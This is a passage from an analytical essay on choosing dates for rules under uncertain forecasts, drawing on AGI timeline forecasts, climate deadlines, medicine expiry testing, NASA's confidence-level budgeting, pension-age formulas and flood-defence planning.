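| Start of the rule | Expected cost if the last 20% falls evenly in 2051–2070 | Expected cost if the last 20% is "never" |
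| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 12.95a | No limit |
| End-2028 | 12.65a | No limit |
| Never | 16a | 12.8a |

So the probability on "never" is harmless in the quantile rule but can determine the best choice here. With a yearly harm b, never starting the rule also has an unlimited expected cost. With a one-off loss, never starting costs at most C, while a rule against an event that never comes keeps costing a every year. Discounting or an expiry date would limit that cost, and end-2028 might then be the best choice again.

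The hazard condition is familiar from maintenance planning, where a firm decides at what age to replace a machine that might fail first. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that a planned replacement age cannot be optimal where the failure rate is falling, whether the firm minimizes its discounted total cost or its average cost per year. Machines wear out, so planners can often assume a rising failure rate, which gives the cost curve a single low point. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) makes this assumption for defibrillators that cost 300 to replace on schedule and 1,200 to replace after a failure. Its only data come from inspections at two, four or six months, which show whether each device still works.

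Technologies that don't exist yet don't wear out in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo has forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides that forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If such AI hasn't arrived before a given term, its chance of arriving during that term is therefore 28%, then 49%, then 35%. Any forecast that leaves some probability on "never" must eventually have a falling hazard rate, because even a small constant risk makes an event certain in the long run. For a one-off loss, a drafter should therefore compare the best date with acting at once and with never acting, rather than stop at the first date that satisfies the condition.

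### Unknown costs and disputed forecasts

Nobody can state b for a technology that doesn't exist, but a rough range for the ratio is often enough to narrow down the date. If everyone agrees that a late year costs between three and nine times as much as an early one, the example distribution puts the date between end-2028 and end-2030. If they agree only that a late year costs more than an early one, the date has to be before end-2034. Anyone who proposes a later date should explain why an early year would cost more than a late one.

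Some errors in the ratio also add more to the expected cost than others. If the true ratio is three, a drafter who assumes nine and chooses end-2028 adds 0.6a, while one who assumes equal costs and chooses end-2034 adds 2a. The costs can also change over time. When EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because standards weren't ready, they were in effect claiming that a was temporarily high.

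The costs of an early rule often fall on different people from the costs of a late one. Suppose that each year the rule is early costs industry €90 million and the public €10 million, and each year it is late costs industry €30 million and the public €270 million. Under the example distribution, the best date is end-2045 for industry and September 2027 for the public. Their combined costs are €100 million per early year and €300 million per late year, a ratio of three, which makes end-2030 the best date overall. Choosing the midpoint of the two groups' best dates, November 2036, would add about €410 million to the expected total cost compared with end-2030. Adding the costs together treats a euro lost by industry and a euro lost by the public as equally bad, which a legislature may reject. It also leaves open whether anyone should be compensated.

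Drafters may disagree about the forecast too. In the earlier example, forecaster A was sure the event would come within 4 years of the start of 2027, and forecaster B spread the probability evenly over 40 years. With b = 3a, A's best date is January 2028 and B's is January 2037. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives October 2028, but a legislature may have no basis for trusting them equally. Minimax regret doesn't use weights. A date's regret under a forecast is how much more it is expected to cost than the best date if that forecast is right. The drafter chooses the date whose largest regret across the forecasts is smallest.

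| Chosen date | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2028 (A's best date) | 0 | 4.05a |
| October 2028 (averaged probabilities) | 0.33a | 3.35a |
| March 2030 (minimax regret) | 2.34a | 2.34a |
| January 2037 (B's best date) | 22.5a | 0 |

Minimax regret is appealing when two camps distrust each other, because it leaves neither with a much larger loss than the other. But it is very sensitive to which forecasts are included. If a third forecaster spreads the event's probability evenly over 400 years, the minimax date jumps from March 2030 to August 2041, while averaging all three forecasts moves the date only from October 2028 to September 2029. Someone still has to decide which forecasts are credible enough to count, and a party that wants a late date has a strong incentive to bring in an extreme forecaster. Averaging with openly stated weights seems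 the safer default for a public rule.

### Harms that grow with delay

The quantile rule assumes that the tenth year of lateness costs as much as the first. For many dangers this is too optimistic, because attackers learn and damage spreads. Suppose that being late costs a times the square of the number of years, so two years late costs 4a and five years late costs 25a, while each early year still costs a. The best date under the example distribution is then September 2030, when F(d) is 23%. It would be the end of 2034 if each late year also cost a. A drafter who expects harm to accelerate can calculate the date in this way, or approximate it by using the quantile rule with a higher b.

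Gneiting explains that if costs grow with the square of the error, and equally in both directions, the best date is the mean rather than a quantile. If they still grow with the square but are higher in one direction, the best date is a related quantity called an expectile. The distribution must have a mean for either to exist, so a drafter who wants to use squared costs with the example distribution must first assign a date to its last 20%.

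For a catastrophe, as b grows without limit, a ÷ (a + b) approaches zero, and the rule should start immediately under any forecast that gives the event some chance of happening soon. The same argument would justify immediate action against every conceivable catastrophe, however expensive the precaution, so it can't help a government with a limited budget choose between them. That choice requires a finite estimate of the harm, even if it is very large and very uncertain.

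### Policies that do not depend on timelines

Some campaigners for a pause in frontier AI development think arguments about timelines are mostly a distraction. They believe the risk is already too high and too close, and that a good policy should make sense whether dangerous AI is two years away or twenty. They also think a policy that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

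They are right whenever the best time to begin has already passed under every credible forecast. This happens if, in all of them, F(d) is at least a ÷ (a + b) at the earliest date the work could be finished. Suppose that b = 9a, which makes the threshold 10%, and that the work takes six years. By end-2032, the example distribution gives the event a 37.5% chance and forecaster B gives it 15%. Both are above 10%, so the work should begin now, whichever forecast is better. A measure that is worth taking even if the event never comes should also begin now under any forecast, because a is then zero or negative.

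With b = 3a, however, the forecasts lead to different start dates. Work should still begin at once under the example distribution, but forecaster B's best date is January 2037, so B would begin in January 2031. A pause in AI development also has a large downside, since each year of it delays whatever benefits new models would have brought. Its supporters can ignore timelines only if they believe that b is very much larger than a. Many of their opponents dispute that belief, and a better forecast wouldn't settle the disagreement.

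Ord's position is between these two. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival than the probabilities alone suggest, but he also thinks people who work on AI risk neglect slow projects. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that deadline, and an author should still write it unless an alternative is nearly as good.

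Even if a policy should start now under every forecast, setting its expiry date may still require a forecast. Under the example distribution, a reporting duty that starts on 1 January 2027 and expires after five years has a 69% chance of ending before the event it was meant to warn of.

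## What a single date leaves out

Even the date that minimizes expected loss will usually be years away from the event. The median of the example distribution is end-2034, but the event has only about a 10% chance of coming within a year of that date (6.25% in 2034 and 3.3% in 2035). A reader could not learn this from a statute that gave only "31 December 2034".

### Scoring a date against the whole forecast

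Statisticians can measure the loss with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At every moment, they compare the forecast probability that the event has happened by then with the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. They square the difference and add it up over time:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt, where H(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on

The score is in years, and lower is better. A single date is equivalent to a forecast that jumps from 0% to 100% on that day. This forecast is completely wrong between that day and the event and has no error at other times, so its score is the number of years by which the date missed.

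The example distribution leaves some probability on "never", so the counting has to stop somewhere. With a cut-off at end-2050, the scores are:

| When the event comes | Full distribution | Bare date, end-2034 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End-2030 | 3.27 | 4 |
| End-2034 | 2.27 | 0 |
| End-2040 | 3.47 | 6 |
| After 2050, or never | 8.47 | 16 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 4.58 | 6.85 |

The bare date scores better than the full distribution if the event comes within about two and a half years of it, which has a 25% probability. On average, the bare date's score is about 50% higher than the full distribution's. Nearly half of the 6.85 years comes from the cases in which the event doesn't happen by 2050. The gap depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off at end-2040, the averages would be 2.72 for the full distribution and 4.35 for the bare date.

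Most of this loss is easy to avoid. Suppose the forecaster publishes three dates with their probabilities (10% by end-2028, 50% by end-2034 and 80% by end-2050) and readers draw straight lines between them. The resulting curve has an expected score of 4.62, almost as good as that of the full distribution.

The logarithmic score is much harsher on a bare date. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A bare date gives every other day a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite unless the event comes on exactly 31 December 2034, which has a chance of about 0.02%. The date still scores badly if it is read more generously, as a 90% chance that the event comes within a year of end-2034. The expected penalty is then 2.09, against 0.32 for the correct figure of about 10%.

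### What a label preserves

A date preserves part of the forecast if it is published with its quantile. People can test a claim like "The event has a 25% chance of happening by 31 December 2030" alongside others of the same kind. If an agency publishes 25% dates for 40 independent events, about 10 should happen by their dates. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way has quantile calibration. Testers only need to know whether each event has happened by its date, so they don't have to wait for the late ones.

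An unlabelled date can't fail any such test. If a legislature writes the end of 2030 into law, the legislators can say they had accepted the risk if the event comes in 2029, or that they were being cautious if it comes in 2045.

Calibration alone is too easy to achieve, however. A forecaster could give tomorrow's date for three-quarters of the events and the year 3000 for the rest, and about a quarter of the events would still come before their dates. Pinball loss penalizes this because it counts the size of each miss. For a 25% date, it adds 0.75 for each year the event comes before the date and 0.25 for each year it comes after. These weights match the quantile rule when setting the date a year too late is three times as bad as setting it a year too early, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by giving the date they actually believe has a 25% chance of coming after the event.

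Under the example distribution, again with a cut-off at end-2050, that date is end-2030 and its expected loss is 2.19. The expected loss would be 2.34 if the agency published end-2028 as its 25% date, and 2.69 if it published end-2034. Doubling the average pinball loss over all possible labels gives the CRPS.

One labelled date still fixes only one point on the curve. A forecaster who was certain that the event would come in 2034 or 2035, with equal chances, would have the same 50% date as the example distribution. A reader who sees only that date loses at least five things:

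| What disappears | In the example distribution | A decision that needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | The middle half of the probability runs from end-2030 to end-2045 | Whether to prepare for one date or several |
| Skew | The 25% date is 4 years before the median, and the 75% date is 11 years after it | How long a temporary measure may have to last |
| Probability on "never" | 20% for after 2050 or never | Whether to buy equipment that is useful only if the event comes |
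| Conditions | The forecaster may have assumed that nobody slows the technology down | Whether the forecast still holds once the rule is in force |
| Differences between those bound | The best date is end-2028 if a late year costs nine times as much as an early one, and end-2034 if they cost the same | Whether to act before the law requires it |

If the distribution pools several forecasters, the date also gives no hint of how far they disagreed.

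### Forecasts move and enacted dates do not

A forecast's median moves later as time passes without the event. In the example distribution, it would be about seven months later if the first nine months of 2027 passed without the event. This shift is consistent with the original forecast, though it can look like the forecaster is making excuses. The original forecast gives a 50% chance of the event by the end of 2034. There is a 75% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2030, which would lower that figure to 33%, and a 25% chance that it will have, which would raise the figure to 100%. The weighted average is still 50%. People who check the forecast only while waiting for the event never see the rise.

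New evidence can move a date much further. The AI Futures Project has published the history of two of its forecasters' medians for AGI, in the sense of AI at least as good as top human experts:

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
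| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, was reconstructed from the 30% chance he gave for 2040. The recent entries are well documented, and between April 2025 and January 2026 both medians moved two to four years later. A legislature that copied either median into a bill could easily have found it out of date before the final vote. Waiting for the experts to converge wouldn't have solved this. From January 2024 to April 2025, Lifland's median moved seven years earlier while Kokotajlo's moved one year later.

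The team also revised its forecasts for reasons other than events. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median partly because the team had corrected its model. By August 2026 the team's forecasts had become slightly shorter again, and all of them now assumed full-speed progress, which only some of the forecasters had assumed earlier. A drafter who compared the January and August medians might therefore think the forecasters had changed their minds, when part of the difference came from the change in definition.

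### How "AI 2027" became a prediction

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that his team wrote *AI 2027* because it thought there was no good scenario that played events all the way through. Such a scenario needs dates. *AI 2027* was published with two versions of a forecasting model, whose medians for a "superhuman coder", an earlier milestone than AGI, were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something, so his AGI median was later than 2027 when the scenario appeared.

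The following winter, press coverage of the team's new model treated the title as a failed forecast. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc claimed in its headline that an expert had predicted humanity would end in 2027 and was now changing his timeline.

The AI Futures Project replied that its members had never been confident of any particular year. Comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new median of about 2030 overstated the change in his forecast, because his earlier median was 2028. Some articles used the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the model's median date. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo a result based on Lifland's inputs.

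The team accepted part of the blame, admitting that it hadn't prominently shown its old medians or its new most likely years. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword, published the different statistics side by side and made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the model's website. These corrections are sensible, but they depend on people reading past the title. A statute's date has the same weakness if its explanation is in an annex, and so does a company's deadline. For example, headlines misreported Google's 2029 target for replacing its encryption as a prediction about quantum computers.

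### Why an explanation may not be enough

Experiments on weather forecasts suggest that people can overlook uncertainty even when the explanation is in front of them. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the deterministic construal error, in which readers mistake a graphic showing uncertainty for a statement of fact.

In one experiment, participants saw a temperature forecast with the best single estimate in the middle of a bracket. The ends of the bracket marked the range in which the temperature would fall with 80% probability. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the upper end for the daytime high and the lower end for the night-time low when asked for the most likely temperatures. The researchers discovered this error by accident, and found that it also led those participants to make worse decisions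 about frost and heat warnings.

The researchers then tried dashed lines, blurred ends, a different layout, a key inside the picture and a plus-or-minus figure, but people kept making the error at about the same rate. The error almost disappeared only when the researchers replaced the picture with text giving the same information, and 94% then identified the right temperatures. Reading the key aloud at the start of a later experiment didn't help, although participants in an earlier one had made fewer errors after their first attempt.

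Even experts can misread probability forecasts. In a study that Joslyn and Savelli review, a third of professional weather forecasters misread a map of the probability of rain, taking deeper colours to mean more rain. People can also misread probabilities given in text. Most respondents in a German study thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. In another experiment, stating both outcomes reduced misreading, for example a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain.

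This evidence doesn't show that the public is better off with a single number. People given only a single temperature expect some error, and they correctly expect larger errors in longer-range forecasts. In the bracket experiment, people who weren't shown the 80% range expected a wider spread of temperatures than those who were. Numerical probabilities also led to better decisions and more trust, whatever people's level of education. Joslyn and Savelli conclude that people should get more information about uncertainty, partly because a single warning can't suit everyone's tolerance for risk.

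Weather is familiar, though, and people see how yesterday's forecast turned out. They have no such experience with AGI or quantum computers, so they may have much less sense of how wrong a date could be. A dated rule is probably safest with a sentence beside the date that gives both outcomes: "On the forecast used, there is a 25% chance that the event comes before this date and a 75% chance that it comes later or never."

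### The dispute over climate deadlines

Some people defend a date they know is falsely precise, because a vague forecast may not get anyone to act. Climate researchers and campaigners have argued about this since October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published a report on 1.5 °C of warming. The report concluded that warming was likely to reach that level between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headline writers turned this range of 12 to 34 years into a 12-year deadline to avoid catastrophe.

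The headlines used only the early end of the range, which is defensible if being late is much worse than being early. They also presented reaching a temperature as a catastrophe. Wagner, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, points out that the world won't end in 2030 if emissions don't fall, and cites the climate scientist Kate Marvel's comparison of climate change to a slope rather than a cliff. On a slope, every year of delay adds harm and action in 2031 is still worthwhile, whereas a "last chance" date implies a single loss after which nothing helps.

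In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) urged the IPCC to challenge the 2030 deadline openly. They feared that politicians under pressure would extend the deadline instead of meeting it. A government could redefine success to let temperatures exceed 1.5 °C for a time, or it could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight without reducing emissions. A declared emergency could also help justify authoritarian measures. If 2030 passed without the expected disaster, people might stop believing climate scientists.

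That last danger isn't specific to 2030. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at a 2017 Nature essay in which seven prominent figures in climate policy warned that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions didn't start to fall after 2020. Three years later, the deadline had passed and campaigners needed to explain why people should keep trying. Stating a probability might reduce this problem, since numerical probabilities seemed to counteract the damage from false alarms in the weather experiments.

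Defenders of climate deadlines replied that such dates are ordinary planning tools. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, notes that climate negotiations and social movements already organize around a temperature target. HotWhopper (2019), a climate blog, derives the dates from that target: staying below 1.5 °C means cutting emissions by 45% by 2030 and to net zero by 2050, and anyone who accepts more warming can adjust the numbers. On this view, the 2030 deadline follows from a goal, so the absence of a disaster that year wouldn't refute the deadline.

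An experiment with more than 1,000 people provides some evidence against the fear that deadlines make people give up. In *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action* (Wells, 2021), one group read a news article that gave a deadline for climate action, another read an article that mentioned a deadline and refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, readers of both articles felt more able to do something about climate change, but only readers of the deadline article were more supportive of political action. These results don't prove that the deadline article was more persuasive than the other one, because both comparisons were with people who had read nothing. The experiment also couldn't test what happens to support once a deadline has passed.

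The stronger argument for a fixed number is that it helps people act together. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), a country normally gains by leaving emissions cuts to others, but fear of crossing a known danger threshold changes that incentive. If every country knows how much effort will avert a disaster, each has a reason to do its share as long as the others do theirs.

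Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that this would work only while uncertainty about the threshold was small. In their experiment, groups of ten had to contribute enough poker chips to avoid a shared loss. 80% of groups succeeded when the threshold was known to be 150 chips, 40% when it could be anywhere from 145 to 155, and none when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

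In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached that amount, against 30% when they knew only that it was between $0 and $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, the share was 70%, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

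These thresholds were amounts of money, so the results apply to dates only by analogy. The closest parallel to a dated milestone comes from an earlier study cited by Hurlstone and colleagues, in which groups also had to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game. This requirement modestly improved their chances of reaching the final threshold.

A legislature can create the same kind of certainty about a legal duty, because it decides when the duty begins and what the penalty is, but not about the event the duty guards against. In Hurlstone and colleagues' game, a group facing the $0–240 range could have agreed on $120, contributed exactly that and still had a 50% chance of losing.

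## Rules that fix a probability and compute the date

Drafters can write a confidence level, a formula or a physical limit into a rule and let someone calculate the date from data, so that the date changes when the data change. Drug regulators and NASA fix a confidence level, while some pension laws and flood plans fix a formula or a physical limit.

| Regime | Input | Computation | Output | Record |
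| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine expiry | Measurements from at least three batches | Time until a 95% confidence limit meets the specification | Shelf life | Data in the application for approval |
| NASA projects | Estimated cost, duration and risks of each task | Simulation of thousands of possible outcomes | A budget and a completion date with a 70% joint chance | Confidence level in the approval decision |
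| Dutch state pension | Projected life expectancy at 65 | Formula in the statute | Pension age, five years ahead | Published projection and formula |
| Thames flood defences | Sea level and other indicators | Time until the defences reach their limit, minus lead time | Date for the next decision | Periodic reviews of the plan |

### Medicine expiry dates

The expiry date on a medicine is a forecast of how long the medicine will keep its quality in storage. FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004), the US edition of an international guideline, recommends that the manufacturer measure properties such as the amount of active ingredient over time, fit a line through the results and extend it into the future. The shelf life can last until a 95% confidence limit around that line first reaches the specification limit.

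Take an invented tablet that must contain at least 95% of the labelled amount of its active ingredient. One batch gives these results:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage of labelled amount | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 97.7 |

The best-fitting line starts at 100% and falls by 0.2 points a month, so it reaches 95% after 25 months. But five measurements leave some doubt about the slope, and this matters more the further the line runs past the last measurement. Since the amount can only fall, the company needs just the lower limit:

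lower limit at month t = 100 − 0.2t − 2.353 × 0.183 × √(1/5 + (t − 6)²/90)

The 0.183 is the estimated scatter of the measurements around the line, and 2.353 is the statistical multiplier for 95% confidence with five measurements. The average test month is 6, and the squared differences between the test months and that average add up to 90. The limit reaches 95% at 21.4 months, so the company could propose a shelf life of 21 months. The confidence requirement makes the limit reach 95% 3.6 months earlier than the best estimate of 25 months.

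Suppose the company tests the batch again at month 18 and finds 96.4%, exactly on the fitted line. The best estimate is still 25 months, but the lower limit now reaches 95% at 23.1 months. The extra measurement extends the shelf life by almost two months, even though the estimated rate of degradation hasn't changed.

If the 95% limit is read loosely as a forecast, it gives a 5% quantile, which the quantile rule would recommend if an expiry date that is too late were 19 times as bad as one that is too early. Strictly, a confidence level describes how often the method would succeed over many studies, and here it applies to the batch average rather than to every tablet. The guideline recommends the same 95% for a headache pill as for a nerve-agent antidote, although the consequences of a premature or overdue expiry date must differ greatly between them.

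Under the guideline, the shelf life should also be no more than twice the period covered by the data, and no more than 12 months beyond it, even with a good statistical analysis. In two FDA examples, each with 12 months of data, the confidence limits meet the specification at 30 and 31 months, but the proposed shelf life is 24 months. If the batches differ too much to combine, the batch with the shortest estimated life determines the date for all.

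The main weakness is the assumption that the medicine will go on degrading as it has so far. A company can test the line only up to its last measurement, so under the guideline it should verify any extrapolated date as new results arrive. ICH, the council behind the guideline, has since written a consolidated replacement, and the 2025 draft keeps both the 95% limit and the duty to verify. ICH adopted the final version in November 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *ICH: Adoption of the ICH Q1 Stability Guideline*.

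### How much usable life the dates leave out

The US government has retested stockpiled medicines since 1986 to avoid replacing those that are still good. Under its Shelf Life Extension Program, FDA laboratories test sealed samples from each lot (a single production run) shortly before the lot expires, and FDA chemists fit a new line to the results. If they predict that every tested property will stay within its specification for more than another year, the lot gets a new expiration date.

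*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 3,005 lots of 122 products. The programme had extended 88% of the lots by at least a year, and the average extension was 66 months. US medicines generally have a labelled shelf life of 12 to 60 months, so the average extension was longer than most original shelf lives.

The 66-month average understates how long these lots would have lasted, because only 18% of the extended lots had failed. Another 35% were still in the programme, and the military had stopped extending the remaining 47% before they failed. But the average depends heavily on a few products. An autoinjector of pralidoxime chloride, a nerve-agent antidote, accounted for 399 of the extended lots, and these averaged 120 months. Without them, the average would be about 56 months.

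The 95% confidence level probably explains only a small part of this unused life, since it shortened the shelf life by less than four months in the tablet example. Missing data must explain much more. A company that applies for approval with a year of measurements can't claim a ten-year shelf life, however slowly its product degrades. Lachman Consultants' *Petition Filed Regarding Rational Expiration Dates of Medications* (2025) describes a petitioner's complaint that manufacturers only have to prove stability up to the date they chose, and have no incentive to test for longer. The post expresses doubt that companies keep dates short for this reason, and warns that unexpected problems, such as nitrosamine impurities, can arise in storage.

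But regulators couldn't simply add 66 months to every label. The programme refused any extension to 12% of the lots, and lots of the same product often differed widely:

| Product | Lots tested | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ciprofloxacin tablets | 242 | All extended, by 12 to 142 months |
| Atropine sulfate autoinjectors | 687 | 28% refused an extension; lots that failed later had lasted 1 to 11 extra years |
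| Mefloquine tablets | 21 | 14 refused an extension; one lot lasted more than 7 extra years |
| Penicillin G procaine powder | 7 | 5 refused an extension; the other 2 extended by more than 5 years |

Diazepam autoinjectors went six years without a refusal, until the 48th lot was refused. Lyon and colleagues concluded that only periodic tests of each lot can assure the quality of medicines with extended expiry dates. Their results apply only to sealed containers in controlled storage, so they don't cover medicines kept in most bathroom cabinets.

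When a cautious expiry date has to cover every lot, a lot of usable medicine is thrown away, and retesting saves much of it. Retesting makes most sense for large, well-kept stocks that are expensive to replace. In 2000 the Pentagon's war reserve held about $87 million of drugs, while the department bought $1.2 billion of drugs every year (Garamone, 2000, *Program Extends Drug Shelf-Life*). The national stockpile for health emergencies still uses the programme, and ASPR's *Inventory Overview* lists cost savings among the criteria for submitting a drug.

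Frequent recalculation also causes a practical problem, because the date printed on the package becomes outdated. FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension* records that the refrigerated shelf life of the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine rose four times in ten months, from 3 months to 4.5 in June 2021, to 6 in July, to 9 in March 2022 and to 11 in April. Health workers had to look up the current date for each lot on the company's website. Some Pfizer-BioNTech vials with a printed expiry date of December 2021 remained usable until the end of 2022. These changes all made the dates later, so a worker who missed one threw away usable vaccine, but missing a change to an earlier date would have been more dangerous.

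### NASA's 70% rule

Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to budget its larger projects at a 70% joint cost and schedule confidence level, meaning a 70% probability of meeting both the budget and the completion date. The project team lists its tasks, estimates a range of costs and durations for each, and adds risks such as a failed test. A computer simulates the project thousands of times. If 700 out of 1,000 simulated projects finish by June 2031 for no more than $600 million, that date and budget have a joint confidence level of 70%. Officials can approve a lower level, but they have to justify it in writing.

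The joint requirement is stricter than a 70% chance of each. If cost and schedule were independent, each would need a probability of about 84%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.70. In practice, late projects tend to be expensive, so the separate probabilities can be lower than 84%, though never below 70%.

A fixed joint probability of meeting cost and schedule targets also doesn't determine a single date. The same project might have a 70% chance of finishing for $650 million by March 2031 and the same chance of finishing for $570 million by the end of 2031. Someone still has to choose between these pairs, and the budget often limits that choice.

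NASA's inspector general audited the process in 2015 and found it useful, but concluded that it would not fix the agency's habitual optimism or unstable funding. The simulation can only include risks the team has thought of, and its result depends on the estimates entered. A team that wants its project approved has a reason to choose narrow ranges.

In 2011, NASA replanned the James Webb Space Telescope for launch in October 2018, but launched it in December 2021, more than three years late. A single miss is weak evidence against a 70% rule, because under that rule three projects in ten should miss at least one of their commitments. The fair test is to count how many projects met both of their original commitments. If auditors counted revised commitments instead, every project could eventually pass. Congress's auditors also track total overruns across all projects, but these are a poor test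 of the confidence level because one huge project can dominate the total.

### Pension ages linked to life expectancy

Pension laws show what happens when a recalculated date affects millions of voters. Several European countries raise the pension age as people live longer. The Dutch statute contains this formula:

V = 2/3 × (L − 20.64) − (P − 67)

L is the projected remaining life expectancy, in years, at age 65 in the year the change would take effect. P is the pension age in the year before, and V is the proposed increase in years. The pension age rises by three months if V is at least 0.25 and otherwise stays the same. With L at 21.1 and P at 67, V is 0.31, so the pension age becomes 67 years and three months. The next increase requires L to reach about 21.4.

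The government has to announce each change five years ahead. In 2022 it announced that the age would rise to 67 years and three months in 2028. For someone born on 1 January 1961, this moved the expected start of the pension from 1 January to 1 April 2028. Denmark gives about 15 years' notice. Its parliament votes on the pension age every five years, and in May 2025 it approved an age of 70 from 2040.

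Longer notice helps people plan, but it makes the forecast less reliable. The Dutch notice period requires a projection of life expectancy five years ahead, and the Danish one commits the state for 15 years on the basis of current trends. A formula can also lower the pension age if the law allows it, though the Dutch one never does. In Portugal the age fell from 66 years and seven months in 2022 to 66 years and four months in 2023, after life expectancy dropped during the pandemic.

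Governments have suspended links between the pension age and life expectancy when they disliked the results. The Netherlands originally raised the pension age by a full year for each extra year of life expectancy. In 2019 it froze the age for two years, and it later adopted a link that raises the age by two-thirds of a year instead. Slovakia replaced its link with a maximum age of 64 in 2019, then restored the link in a law passed in 2022. With a formula, legislators don't have to choose each new date, but they can still change the formula. The change is visible because they have to pass a law to override a published calculation.

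### Flood defences and rising seas

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot and colleagues, 2013) describes how planners of flood defences can avoid committing to a single forecast of sea level. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective, called an adaptation tipping point. They then map which measures could follow it, and monitor signs that a tipping point is approaching. They may know fairly well the sea level at which a defence becomes inadequate, even if they don't know the year the sea will reach it.

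Suppose a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen 50 cm above a baseline. The sea has already risen 10 cm, and a replacement takes 25 years to plan and build. The city has to decide when the remaining rise will take exactly 25 years:

level at which to decide = 50 cm − (rate of rise × 25 years)

| Rate of rise | Time until the barrier's limit | Time until the decision | Sea level at the decision |
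| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 mm a year | 80 years | 55 years | 37.5 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 40 years | 15 years | 25 cm |
| 20 mm a year | 20 years | Already 5 years late | Already passed |

A fixed trigger level can therefore fail when the rise accelerates. The city might plan for a rise of 5 mm a year and wait until the sea has risen 37.5 cm. If the sea is rising by 10 mm a year by then, the city will have only 12.5 years for a 25-year project. Planners have to monitor the rate as well as the level, and update the trigger.

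The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, applies this approach to London and the rest of the tidal Thames. The agency monitors indicators including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan periodically. In the 2023 update, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency also set 2040 as the date for choosing what should succeed the present barrier system, so that the new system can be ready by 2070.

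Those dates still depend on projections, because a 30-year lead time requires an estimate of how fast the sea will rise over the next 30 years, and tide gauges measure only the rise so far. The method reduces the damage from a bad estimate because planners can correct it at each review, provided that the estimate doesn't change faster than they can build.

### Why the method is harder to use for one-off events

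These calculations all benefit from repeated cases or measurements. FDA chemists can compare thousands of predictions with later tests, and humanitarian funds that pay out on a flood forecast can check the forecasts against many past floods. No such record will exist for the first cryptographically relevant quantum computer before it arrives.

Medicines and sea levels also have a measurable quantity that approaches a known limit. Engineers can count a quantum computer's components and measure their error rates, but the size of the machine they need falls when someone invents a more efficient attack. AI researchers have many benchmarks but don't agree on which score would amount to AGI. Progress in both fields can also come in jumps, so extrapolating from past measurements may be a poor guide to the next few years.

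The third condition missing for AGI is an agreed model. Chemists can defend a straight-line model of how many medicines degrade, and demographers have standard ways to project life expectancy. NASA's projects are the most similar to new technology because each is partly unique, but the team usually knows which tasks it has to finish. Nobody has such a list for AGI. A rule could instead name a forecasting panel and a method for combining its answers, but the resulting forecast could still be wrong.

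Automatic recalculation then creates a problem of its own. Suppose a statute starts a duty on the date by which the panel gives the event a 25% chance, counted from the latest forecast. Under the example distribution, if the event doesn't happen and the panel learns nothing else, the date moves like this:

| Forecast recalculated on 1 January | New 25% date | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | End-2030 | 4.0 |
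| 2029 | March 2032 | 3.2 |
| 2031 | End-2033 | 3.0 |
| 2033 | December 2035 | 2.9 |

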